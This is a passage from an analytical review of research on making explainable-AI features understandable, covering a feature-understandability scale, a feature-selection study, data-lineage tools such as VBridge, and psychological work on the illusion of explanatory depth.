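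| Feature–outcome relation | The model should use it; it is important for the outcome; its influence is fair | The same three statements |

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether this grouping also fitted the other half of the ratings. The fit was good for categorical features and acceptable for numerical ones. The researchers had set a limit of 0.08 on one measure of misfit, which was 0.051 for categorical features and 0.081 for numerical ones. When they treated all the statements as a single group, the misfit rose to 0.160 and 0.260.

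People answered the statements consistently, but the researchers did not compare the ratings with answers to factual questions, so the results do not show that people who rate a feature highly understand it. One statement, that a definition would be easy to find, barely concerns knowledge, because someone who has never heard of creatinine can truthfully agree with it.

The three statements about the outcome are a bigger problem, because they measure opinions about whether the feature belongs in the model. A focus group participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair. The researchers decided that fairness was a valid concern but had nothing to do with understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about it. They also drafted statements about whether people knew how a change in the feature would affect the outcome. Those came closest to measuring understanding of the model,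 but none of them are in the final scale.

The two groups matter because the later studies average all the statements into one score. Suppose the bank's applicants understand "region" perfectly but think it has no place in a loan decision. They give it 5 on the six statements about understanding and 1 on the other three, for an average of 33 / 9 = 3.67. They only half understand "credit score" but consider it obviously relevant. They give it 3 on the five statements about understanding and 5 on the other three. Its average is 30 / 8 = 3.75, which is higher than the score for "region" even though the applicants understand "region" better.

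An ethicist might welcome a lower score for region, but a developer could not tell from the score whether people found region confusing or unfair. Similarly, the missing dates of birth in the child welfare model would have scored lower for lacking what Zytek and colleagues call meaning, although screeners understood the feature. Developers could avoid this ambiguity by averaging only the first group of statements. The factor analysis supports this approach because it showed that the two groups measure different things.

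### From scores to a model

In October 2026 Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used the scale to choose features for two public datasets. The first describes 7,043 telephone customers with 19 features, and the task is to predict who will switch to another company. The second has 24 features from medical check-ups of 55,692 people, and the task is to predict who smokes. The method has six steps:

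1. Ask people to rate the features and average the ratings. Each participant rated about half the features in one dataset, and each feature received about 30 sets of ratings.
2. Set aside 30% of the data for testing.
3. Rank the features by recursive feature elimination. The software trains a random forest, which is a model that combines many decision trees. It then removes the feature the forest relies on least, trains a new forest on the rest, and repeats.
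4. Plot the features from most to least important and cut the list at the elbow, where the curve flattens out. This kept nine telephone features and eight medical ones.
5. Keep the five of these with the highest understandability scores.
6. Train and tune a random forest on those five.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second forest on the five most important features, regardless of how well people understood them.

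Cutting the list first protects accuracy, since a familiar feature can enter the model only if it is also informative. It also limits how much the scores can change the selection. In the medical data, using the scores changed only two features, replacing serum creatinine and a liver enzyme called GTP with age and weight.

The same team had tried a rougher version in April. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) used the same datasets but recruited raters through personal contacts, who passed the survey on. Only 54 of the 163 responses were usable, which gave each feature about 13 or 14 sets of ratings. The team always kept the ten most important features and then chose the five most understandable, whereas in October the elbow determined how many important features to keep. They also tried several ranking methods and types of model, and kept decision trees and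 random forests. Test accuracy fell slightly in three of the four comparisons. The largest loss was 1.5 percentage points, for the decision tree on the telephone data.

The April study had no user evaluation, so the researchers judged the explanations themselves and found the new ones more understandable "at face value". But one sample explanation describes monthly charges of 165.83 as below average, while an October explanation based on the same dataset describes 96.05 as above average, so at least one of them is wrong. Another gives a customer's tenure as 6,487.79, which is more than 540 years because the dataset counts tenure in months. The most likely cause is a mistake in converting rescaled values back to their original units. Monthly charges are easy to understand, but an incorrect explanation would still leave a reader with a false belief about them.

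### Low scores for simple features

The lowest-rated features in April were "partner" in the telephone data and "hearing (left)" in the medical data. Both words are familiar, but Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people did not recognise the scale of measurement. *Explainable artificial intelligence driven insights into smoking prediction using machine learning* (Aishwarya, Siddalingaswamy and Chadaga, 2025) describes a closely related dataset in which hearing is 1 if normal and 2 if impaired, so a rater who assumed that a higher number meant better hearing would be wrong.

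If a feature is hard to understand because of how it is coded, removing it is the wrong remedy. A designer could instead write "hearing in left ear: normal" without making the model worse. The scale does not distinguish a bad label from a difficult concept, so developers may discard features that only needed rewording.

This may have happened to "tenure" in October. It was among the five most important telephone features, but it evidently scored lower than "total charges", which replaced it in the model. One sample explanation covers a customer who pays 96.05 a month and has paid 1,740.70 in total. If the bill has stayed the same, this person has been a customer for about 18 months. Most people would probably find "customer for 18 months" easier to understand than a total they have to divide by a monthly charge. Accuracy may have held up because the total and monthly charges together still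 indicate roughly how long someone has been a customer.

In April, the researchers also split categorical features into yes/no columns, and each column kept the original feature's score. Explanations then contained phrases such as "their contract category is not One year", the kind of wording that had frustrated social workers in Colorado. A person who understands contracts may still struggle with that phrase, so a high score for the original feature does not show that people will understand its columns.

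### Accuracy and ratings in October

The October models performed almost identically. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of people the model classified correctly in each group (leavers and stayers, or smokers and non-smokers). Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Features | Mean score for understandability | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, understandable | Internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract | 4.16 | 75.25% |
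| Telephone, informative | Tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | 3.96 | 75.35% |
| Medical, understandable | Height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight | 3.79 | 75.54% |
| Medical, informative | GTP, serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | 3.54 | 75.40% |

The largest loss on any measure was in the share of departing customers the model identified, which fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. This supports the claim that choosing understandable features need not reduce accuracy much, at least where informative features have familiar substitutes. It provides little evidence about fields where all the informative features are obscure. Rossberg and colleagues thought important and understandable features were unlikely to overlap in every dataset.

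The gain in understandability was also small. Mean scores rose by 0.20 and 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 5 to 6% of the possible range. The gap between the best- and worst-rated features was already narrow, with scores from 3.52 to 4.52 for telephone features and from 2.94 to 4.00 for medical ones. The gains were a fifth of that gap or slightly more in each dataset.

Rossberg and colleagues then calculated SHAP values for ten cases from each dataset and used a template to turn the values into sentences. Each explanation gave the prediction, listed the features that supported it in order of influence, and ended with any that counted against it. For numerical features, it also showed whether the value was above or below average.

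They recruited 126 people online for the evaluation and excluded seven, three because they did not speak English and four because of unusual response times. Of the remaining participants, 59 rated explanations one at a time. These participants saw two pairs from each dataset and rated every explanation on ten statements, for a total score between 10 and 50. The explanations with understandable features scored an average of 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data. Neither difference was statistically significant, and all the averages were close to 30, the middle of the scale.

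The other 60 participants saw both explanations of the same case side by side and chose the one they understood better. Each made five choices per dataset, which gave 300 for each:

| Dataset | Chose the understandable version | Chose the informative version | Difference in ratings (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 185 | 115 | 1.03 |
| Medical | 200 | 100 | 0.08 |

Both preferences were statistically significant. After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the probability of choosing the understandable version at 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the medical data.

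### Why the choices and the ratings disagree

People clearly preferred one version but rated the two almost the same. Rossberg and colleagues put more weight on the preference. They argue that a direct comparison is more sensitive and that nobody has validated their adapted rating questionnaire. They also suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference in the ratings.

A small sample is a reasonable explanation for the telephone data, where the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 2.5 points to a loss of 0.5. It is a poor explanation for the medical data, where the interval runs from an improvement of about 1 point to a loss of 0.8. The study therefore had enough participants to rule out all but a very small gain on the medical questionnaire. The medical data also produced the stronger preference.

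A likelier reason is that the two methods measure different things. The side-by-side comparison shows which version people prefer, but not by how much. Participants could not answer "no difference", so if most people found one version even slightly easier, the result could be a two-to-one majority. Someone who sees "GTP" next to "weight" can also spot the unfamiliar word at once, whereas a bank's customer or a patient would normally receive only one explanation.

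The study's design also made this preference likely. The researchers asked members of the public which features sounded understandable, put those features into explanations, and asked other members of the public which explanations they understood better. The result usefully confirms that the ratings carry over from single features to whole sentences, but it isn't evidence that people learned more about the model.

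The rating questionnaire has a different weakness, because it can give explanations higher scores for creating misplaced confidence. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements, one of which is that the explanation leads them to believe the model will be accurate for all reasonable inputs. The models had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, so this belief was wrong, but agreeing with the statement raised the explanation's score. Another statement is that the explanation lets them understand the model's logic. A participant could agree after reading five feature names, without being able to predict what the model would do for anyone else.

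Overconfidence may also affect the scores used to select the features. Rossberg and colleagues list it as one possible reason the scores were so close together, along with raters wanting to appear knowledgeable and the features really being easy. Overrating every feature by the same amount would not change their order, but people may overrate familiar terms the most. Most applicants would say they know what "missed payments" means, but few could say how the bank counts them. A rater who has never heard of GTP probably realises this and gives it a lower score. Selecting by score would then favour the features that people are most likely to misunderstand without noticing.

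Height, which was in both medical models, is another feature that people can understand without understanding its role in a model. Aishwarya and colleagues found that height differed between smokers and non-smokers more than any other measurement they tested, probably because men are taller and more of the men in the data smoked. A reader who is told that a model predicted smoking partly because of above-average height must either find this baffling or invent a reason for it.

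Rossberg and colleagues call for future studies to measure objective comprehension. They intend the scale for the people who will receive the explanations, but their raters were members of the public. A doctor would probably rate GTP as easy to understand and might find it more useful than weight, so the same procedure could select different features for a clinic.

### The cost of using only five features

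Both models in each comparison had just five features, a limit Rossberg and colleagues set to keep explanations short and avoid overloading readers. The near-identical accuracies therefore show only that preferring understandable features loses little accuracy among five-feature models.

The researchers also trained forests with all the features on 50 random splits of each dataset, to check that their results did not depend on the split. These forests had balanced accuracies of 73.3% for the telephone data and 83.1% for the medical data. The five-feature models did slightly better than this on the telephone data, so the limit apparently did not reduce accuracy there, but they did more than seven points worse on the medical data.

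The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the five-feature models but left the full ones almost entirely on their default settings. Tuning usually helps, so the true gap may be wider. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the medical results varied by only about 0.3 points between splits. Other teams' results also suggest that the data can support a better model. Aishwarya and colleagues list two earlier studies of datasets almost identical in size that reached 83.3% and 84.7%, although these are ordinary accuracies, so they are not directly comparable. Their own random forest reached 80% on a sample of only 2,000 people, half of them smokers.

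The loss would matter to the people the model describes. When the understandable medical model classified someone as a smoker, it was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the full model. It found more of the smokers (95.1% against 86.9%), but only by wrongly labelling many more non-smokers. Each of those non-smokers could receive an explanation of a false conclusion in clear, familiar terms.

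Using all the features and mentioning only five would restore the accuracy, but the explanation would again leave out part of what the model used. Rossberg and colleagues suggest testing methods that build understandability into training. In April, they had described one version, in which developers would weight understandability against accuracy and adjust the weight for each field and audience. To set that weight sensibly, developers would need to know how much real understanding people gain from an extra quarter of a point on the scale, which nobody has measured yet.

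## The view that explanations should show the data beneath a feature

Most people know what a mean heart rate is, so it would probably score well for understandability. A doctor could still object to seeing nothing else. Suppose a monitor records two fictitious patients' heart rates every ten minutes for an hour:

| Patient | Readings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 121, 119, 120, 121, 119 | 120 |
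| 2 | 130, 130, 130, 70, 130, 130 | 120 |

On this view, an explanation should lead from each feature back to the records behind it. A doctor would want to know what happened to patient 2 at the fourth reading, or whether the sensor had slipped, but "Mean heart rate: 120" gives no reason to look. A value's data lineage is the history of where it came from and what software did to it.

*Before the Clinic* (2025), drawing on earlier research with clinicians, reports that intensive care staff want to see the change in a patient's state that led to a prediction. A six-hour decline in a consciousness score means more to them than the latest score.

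### How VBridge works

The best-documented tool of this kind is *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which came out of the heart surgery project that Zytek and colleagues drew on. The team worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, who had an average of 17 years' experience. The team trained models to predict five types of complication from the records of 1,826 patients, 456 of whom had at least one. The records contained about 2.9 million lab results, vital signs and other measurements, or roughly 1,600 per patient. The models received summaries of these measurements, such as the mean, standard deviation and trend of a child's pulse during surgery.

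All six clinicians wanted to check the original records behind features that interested them. One said that doing this by hand "without any clues" would take 10 to 20 minutes. VBridge shortens the search in four steps:

1. When the software computes a feature, it stores the path from the result back to the records it used.
2. The screen lists the features with their SHAP values. Everything computed from the same signal forms one group, whose attributions add up to a total, and the user can open the group to see its parts.
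3. When the user selects a feature, the screen draws a line from it to a chart of the original measurements, with a reference range from similar patients.
4. An "explain" button highlights the stretches of the chart that most influenced the feature.

The fourth step is the hardest. VBridge measures how much each stretch of the signal affects the feature. A common technique is to remove part of the data and measure the change in the prediction, but removing a few of a patient's thousands of records barely changes it. VBridge slides a window along the signal, replaces the readings inside with a straight line, and recomputes the feature. If the feature was x before and x′ after, the influence of that stretch is (x − x′) / |x|. For patient 2, a line from the third reading to the fifth would turn the 70 into 130 and raise the mean from 120 to 130. The influence is (120 − 130) / 120 ≈ −0.08, so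 the dip stands out.

Cheng and colleagues describe a linear fit to the points in the window. If this is an ordinary least-squares fit, it would preserve the mean and the overall trend, so the method would yield nothing for those two of the three summaries.

The reference range raises a similar problem. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing a patient with similar patients as an established convention among clinicians, and the VBridge clinicians asked for it. But the VBridge paper defines the range as the 95% confidence interval of the low-risk group's mean. That interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average, and it shrinks as the group grows. In one case study, the group was 550 healthy infants. If their values followed a bell curve, over 90% of them would fall outside the range. The clinicians saw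 several signals with no warnings, so the software may use a wider range than the paper describes. Either way, a display of raw data still depends on its designers' choices.

### What the clinicians did with it

One clinician reviewed the case of a two-month-old for whom the model predicted a high risk of cardiac complications. As he had expected, the two most influential features were the length of the operation and the time on a heart-lung machine. He then opened the records for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and saw that it had started to rise after 2pm. He first blamed the heart-lung machine, but it had taken over at about 3pm and lactate was already high at 3:11, too soon for the machine to have caused the rise. Then he noticed a sudden drop in pulse at around 2:30. He thought this marked a rescue and was the more likely explanation. He could not have worked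 out this order of events from means and trends.

The other case went the opposite way. A chief physician with 20 years' experience first read an 11-month-old's records and found no solid evidence of risk, although the model predicted lung complications. The explanation then led her to a blood measurement that cardiac surgeons tend to overlook. She realised it might indicate anaemia, which would make the child more vulnerable to infection, and she came to agree with the model's prediction.

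The VBridge case studies do not report whether either child developed complications, so they do not show whether the clinician was right. Both clinicians in the case studies had helped develop the tool. Two others gave feedback after seeing the case studies and trying VBridge, and all four praised it. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of clinicians' decisions or compare VBridge with a version that lacked the links to the records. With 1,600 measurements per patient, a doctor looking for something abnormal will often find it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who start from a prediction and then look for evidence may simply confirm the prediction.

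### Network logs

Security analysts had a more practical reason to want the raw data. Zytek and colleagues describe a model for detecting computers infected with malware that finds its controller by trial and error. The malware generates a long list of internet addresses from a formula. The attacker runs the same formula and registers one of the addresses, and the infected computer tries them until one responds. The model's features included the number of failed address lookups and how random the addresses appeared.

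The analysts found the relevant log entries more useful than these features because they had to investigate the specific addresses anyway. Four hundred failed lookups might come from an infection, or from a badly configured printer requesting the same missing address all day. An analyst could probably tell which by glancing at the log.

The designer still has to pick out the relevant entries. *NLLog* (2026) presents a method that calculates SHAP values for a model's features, then divides each value among the log sentences behind the feature. The analyst sees at most 15 sentences, each scored by how far it pushed the prediction towards "anomaly" or "normal". This goes further than VBridge, whose highlights stop at the feature.

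Even well-chosen log entries may not be enough. Security practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) wanted reports to do more than list logs, because they often could not tell a real attack from a false alarm without knowing what the affected machine was for. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a system that learns which contextual information analysts use and suggests it for new alerts. The system raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per task by 24%, though the participants were not security analysts.

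### Satellite readings that nobody took

*MTV* (Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built for engineers at a satellite company whose spacecraft each send back about 37,000 signals. The tool's model flags unusual stretches for the engineers to discuss. Signals often have gaps, which the software filled by repeating the last valid reading, as the engineers had requested.

In one temperature signal, the model flagged a stretch that looked odd even beside its closest matches, and an engineer tagged it "investigate". He suspected a gap in the data and suggested checking two related signals. A colleague found nothing wrong with those, but after switching from a six-hour to a six-minute view, saw a flat line where the software had filled a gap by repeating one value. A third engineer changed the tag to "normal". Many of the model's other anomalies were also caused by missing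 values.

The engineers had been looking at a chart of the signal from the start, but it misled them because it showed imputed values in the same way as measured ones. Zytek and colleagues therefore recommend flagging imputed values, and they consider knowing which values were measured part of being able to trace a feature.

A flag should also show the value the model used. For applicant B at the fictitious bank, the loan officer would learn more from "income not known; the model used 40,000" than from "income: not known".

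### Tracing a feature and recomputing it

Zytek and colleagues give "test grade over time" as an example of a feature that is trackable but not simulatable. It obviously comes from a student's test grades, but nobody could recompute it from the name, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

The two formulas can give results with opposite signs. If a student's four grades are 40, 80, 80 and 60, the trend line rises by 6 points per test, but the latest grade is 5 points below the average of 65. An instructor who sees the four grades beside "test grade over time" still does not know whether the model received +6 or −5, or therefore whether it treated the student as improving or slipping.

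A trackable display must identify the records that went into the value, the period they cover, and any records the software filled in or left out. A simulatable display must also give the formula, the units, and the rules for special cases, such as whether a missed test counts as zero. The user must be able to follow the formula. A statistician could recompute a standard deviation from its name alone, but many instructors could not.

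Zytek and colleagues say that links to the data and flags for imputed values would give the heart surgery clinicians the simulatable features they needed. By the taxonomy's definitions, these additions only make a feature trackable. Zewe reports that part of the clinicians' complaint was that they did not understand how the software had computed values such as the trend in heart rate, and a chart of the heart rate does not show how the trend was computed.

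### Detail and accuracy in a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested whether fuller explanations help people understand a system. They distinguished soundness, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is, from completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program had picked for them. The program found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their playlists, and then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Participants received explanations on paper in one of four versions:

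| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. The score for understanding covered both the session and a final questionnaire. It was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

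Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest version of the explanation, and most of the group with the medium version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People with either of the highly complete versions named an average of 4.6 features that the program did not use, compared with 6.3 for everyone else.

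The group that received accurate detail without the overview (high soundness, low completeness) had some of the worst scores. People in the two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person against 3.3). They also looked less at the overview or its nearest equivalent, apparently because the trees took up their attention. But oversimplifying was also a problem, since the three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the one-feature rule.

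Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The study also varied how much of the program's workings the explanations covered, not whether they showed the raw data beneath a feature. Its most useful result for disaggregation is probably that people did poorly when they saw one part of the system in detail and little of the rest. Showing people many heart rate charts without explaining how the model uses them could have the same effect.

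### When there is too much to look at

One objection to showing more data is that it can overwhelm users. Child welfare screeners had already found a list of features too long, and the records behind those features would be much longer. *PROVEX* (2025) addresses this problem in security software that displays an attack as a network of programs, files and connections. The network can be so dense that the abnormal part is hard to find, so PROVEX highlights the most suspicious links, such as a web server starting a command shell. The evidence that this helps is feedback from colleagues and the team's own analysis. Raw records may also expose personal information that a summary would hide.

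Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, measured how showing professionals selected data affected their work. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions in overnight recordings of patients, with or without help from a model. The transparent version of the model highlighted the parts of the recording that contributed most to each detection. The highlighting covered only one minute and ten channels, and left out weak contributions. When specialists used this version to check their work afterwards, their median performance in identifying individual disruptions was about 30% better than with the same model and no explanation. Scoring took longer this way, and most participants preferred having help from the start, which was faster.

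This is better evidence than the VBridge interviews, but it has two weaknesses. The transparent version also showed the model's confidence, so the highlights may not account for all of the benefit. And the researchers judged performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the model, so specialists who deferred to the model more would tend to score better.

### Knowing where a number came from

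Raw data can also mislead people about what the model did with it, as the dates of the missed payments could mislead the loan officer. The clinician who found the drop in pulse at 2:30 wondered whether the model had "captured" it and pressed the "explain" button. The explanation mostly highlighted the later period, when the child was on the heart-lung machine. He thought the model should also have used the earlier drop, but decided that it had used the most critical records and was trustworthy.

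The highlights could not support that conclusion. They mark the readings that changed a feature, such as the standard deviation of the pulse, and a reading can change a feature greatly even if that feature hardly affects the prediction. The model received only summaries of the pulse, so it could not respond to one drop and ignore another. The clinician's mistake is understandable, since the paper describes the highlights as influential "from the model's point of view".

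Kraft and colleagues' highlights do not have this problem to the same degree, because their model takes the recording itself as input and the attributions describe the recording's effect on the prediction. *GRAIL* (2026) does something similar for named regions of a signal. To measure a region's contribution, it replaces that region with a realistic estimate of what the signal would look like without it. Earlier methods used a flat line or random noise as the replacement, and this arbitrary choice often dominated the result.

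A model that receives only summaries cannot respond to details the summaries leave out, so no highlighting method can show such a response. The chart is still valuable, because a doctor who sees patient 2's dip and knows the model received only the mean can weigh the dip appropriately. But a doctor who assumes the model has already accounted for the dip may do nothing about it.

A designer could print "the model received only the average" beside the chart, but readers may not absorb it. Every participant in Kulesza and colleagues' study had a complete list of the information the program used, yet each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant had read the list several times before asking whether the program used the lyrics.

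## The view that easy explanations create false understanding

People believe they understand how things work in far more detail than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called the illusion of explanatory depth. People often notice the gaps only when they have to explain something, as Kulesza and colleagues asked their listeners to do. The worry about easy explanations is that a familiar feature name could produce the same illusion about a model.

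### Rating, explaining and rating again

As Gaviria and Corredor describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), Rozenblit and Keil's procedure has five steps:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
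4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the original scale.

Ratings fell by an estimated 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the usual spread in the ratings, based on two of the original studies. People overrated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films, so the illusion is not just a general tendency to boast. It was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms.

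Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, repeated the procedure without the fourth step in three studies with 607 people. They mainly wanted to know whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse, and it barely did. But they also asked five trained judges to read the explanations and score each person's understanding on the same scale:

| Study and group | What people explained | First self-rating | Self-rating after explaining | Judges' score |
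|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, felt powerful | Devices | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 1, felt powerless | Devices | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 1, felt powerful | Procedures | 4.43 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| 1, felt powerless | Procedures | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| 2, felt powerful | Devices | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 2, felt powerless | Devices | 3.45 | 3.14 | 3.54 |
| 3, everyone | Devices | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

Ratings for devices fell in every group, while those for procedures showed no significant change, which is a solid replication. The judges' scores fit the idea of an illusion less well, because in three of the five device groups they were at least as high as people's first ratings. By that measure, people in those three groups rated themselves about right at first and too low after explaining.

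Only the third study produced a large gap between self-ratings and judges' scores. Its participants were much older on average and, unlike participants in the second study, could not win a prize for good answers, so they may have written less than they knew. Either way, a drop in self-ratings does not prove that perceived understanding exceeded tested understanding.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* raises a different problem. In three preregistered studies, trying to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, led people to say they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. If explaining only exposed gaps in people's knowledge of zippers, their ratings of how well they understood snow should not have changed. Perhaps trying to explain something makes people humbler in general, or stricter about what they count as understanding.

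### Four causes

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which can operate together. One is that people get little practice at explaining. They often recall facts and follow recipes, but they seldom explain how things such as zippers work, so they rarely find out whether they can.

Another reason people overestimate their understanding is that it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. A person who cannot name the capital of Mongolia immediately knows that they can't. But someone explaining how a zipper works could stop after saying that the slider pushes the teeth together, or go on to the shape of the teeth and why they hold under tension.

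People also confuse what they can see with what they know. When they look at a bicycle, they can work out how the pedals drive the wheel, and they mistake this for knowing it from memory. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites research in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

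For feature names, the most important cause of false understanding is confusing a label with a mechanism. Most people can say that a toilet's handle releases water from the tank, the water clears the bowl, and the tank refills. That description covers the main parts and what each one does, but it leaves out why water pouring into the bowl empties it and what stops the tank from overflowing. Because people know the top level, they assume they could explain the levels below it if asked. Gaviria and Corredor give the example of someone who knows which natural disasters are associated with climate change and therefore assumes they understand how it works, including how greenhouse gases affect infrared light.

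Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) criticize the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. They argue that people first rate how well they know what a device does and then, after explaining it, rate how well they know how its parts work. If so, both ratings could be accurate, because they answer different questions.

Rozenblit and Keil had tested part of this idea by including natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes. A tide has no function, so nobody can mistake knowing its function for knowing its mechanism. The illusion still appeared, though it may have been a little smaller than for devices. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor. The result does not rule out a broader confusion over labels, because people could still mistake knowing the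 label "the Moon's gravity" for knowing how tides work.

Better evidence comes from *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013). When people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy. A person can give reasons for a carbon tax using only labels ("it cuts emissions"), without explaining how the tax works, so listing reasons doesn't prompt them to notice what they don't know.

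### From a familiar name to false understanding

"Participation" is a label in this sense, and the argument against abstracted features runs roughly like this:

1. Readers give a familiar name their own meaning.
2. The name hides the feature's formula, which can differ from the readers' meaning in ways that affect the prediction.
3. The name also removes the signs that something is missing, so readers do not go looking for the formula.
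4. Readers judge how well they understand a feature by how familiar and complete it seems, not by testing themselves.
5. So abstracted features push perceived understanding further above tested understanding than detailed features do.

An instructor who reads "participation: low" might well think it covers forum posts and questions to the lecturer, when the feature counts only videos and homework. The estate professional who misread "number of households" in the Pyreal study made the same kind of mistake. Researchers could check how common such mistakes are by asking instructors what "participation" includes before showing them the definition. If most of them correctly answered videos and homework, or said they didn't know, the first premise would be false.

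The hidden formula matters much less if the designer asks instructors what they mean by participation and builds the feature to match. This could be tested by giving instructors the raw records of ten students and asking them to rank the students by participation. If their ranking matched the feature's, not knowing the formula would have done them little harm.

The claim about missing signs has some indirect support. Readers are likely to look for a definition of a feature called x12 or GTP, but not of one called "participation." Using the rate-and-explain procedure, Marsh's team at Lehigh University found that people's ratings fell when they saw their own explanations as incomplete. In research summarized by the Institute for PR, people who thought about a negative event more abstractly came up with fewer possible causes and felt less uncertain about why it had happened. An instructor who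 sees only "participation" may likewise think of fewer reasons for a low score and feel surer of them. Researchers could test the claim about missing signs by putting definitions behind links and counting clicks. The claim would fail if people opened the definition of "participation" as often as that of GTP.

More evidence suggests that people judge their understanding by superficial cues. Zemla and Corral review studies in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better if they heard that scientists understood it, or if they had access to the internet. In another study, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane grew more confident that they could land one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in authority adds to the problem, because people assume that a shallow explanation from a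 trusted source is deep. The premise that people judge their understanding by superficial cues would be wrong if readers' confidence that they understood each feature closely followed their scores on questions about it.

Professional knowledge may not protect people either. According to Gaviria and Corredor, graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. One possible reason is that people claim the knowledge they think they should have, as an instructor might with the meaning of participation. Gaviria and Corredor's earlier research supported this idea, but their 2024 experiment with 255 students found no direct effect.

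Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that abstracted features create a stronger illusion than detailed ones, because an illusion that affected both equally would be no reason to prefer either. Chromik and colleagues have since looked for the illusion in people reading explanations of AI, but psychological research on how people understand everyday objects tests more directly whether abstraction itself raises confidence.

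### Whole staplers and dismantled ones

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010), in *Missing the trees for the forest*, attributed the illusion to abstract thinking. Making a list, for example, is "getting organised" in abstract terms and "writing things down" in concrete terms. Across six studies, they reported a smaller illusion in people who tended to think concretely or had been prompted to.

In one of these studies, some participants rated how well they understood "how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work", rather than how a ballpoint pen works. They gave lower initial ratings than the other participants, and their ratings changed less after they tried to explain it. In another study, participants began by explaining either why or how they did ordinary things such as driving a car or getting dressed. Those who explained how showed a smaller illusion afterwards, but their initial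 ratings were no lower than those of participants who explained why. This does not fit the theory well, because if abstract thinking inflates confidence, those who explained why should have given higher initial ratings.

Körner and colleagues found little support for the theory. In two of their studies, participants took a standard 25-item questionnaire on abstract thinking, and their scores had almost no correlation with the drop in their self-ratings (−0.07 in one study and between −0.04 and 0.04 in the other).

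They then looked at six p-values that Alter and colleagues had reported. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. When an effect is real, significant results tend to have p-values well below the usual threshold of 0.05. These six were spread more evenly than one would expect even from studies with only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect. Six p-values are too few to settle the question, and Körner and colleagues measured abstract thinking without prompting it directly. Still, the 2010 paper is weak evidence that abstraction causes false understanding.

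Zemla and Corral tested a simpler idea, which does not depend on anyone's style of thinking. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler, a car and an air fryer. Half saw a photograph of each device in one piece, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and the whole version scored higher for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment without photographs, students who had answered true-or-false questions about how devices work also gave lower ratings than those who had answered questions about what they do.

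Zemla and Corral assigned the photographs at random, so the two groups presumably had similar knowledge of staplers. Seeing the whole device still raised ratings by more than a point, about three times the typical drop for devices in the studies by Körner and colleagues. Zemla and Corral did not measure what students knew, so the higher ratings were not necessarily the wrong ones. Many students may have taken "how a stapler works" to mean how to use it, which most people do know.

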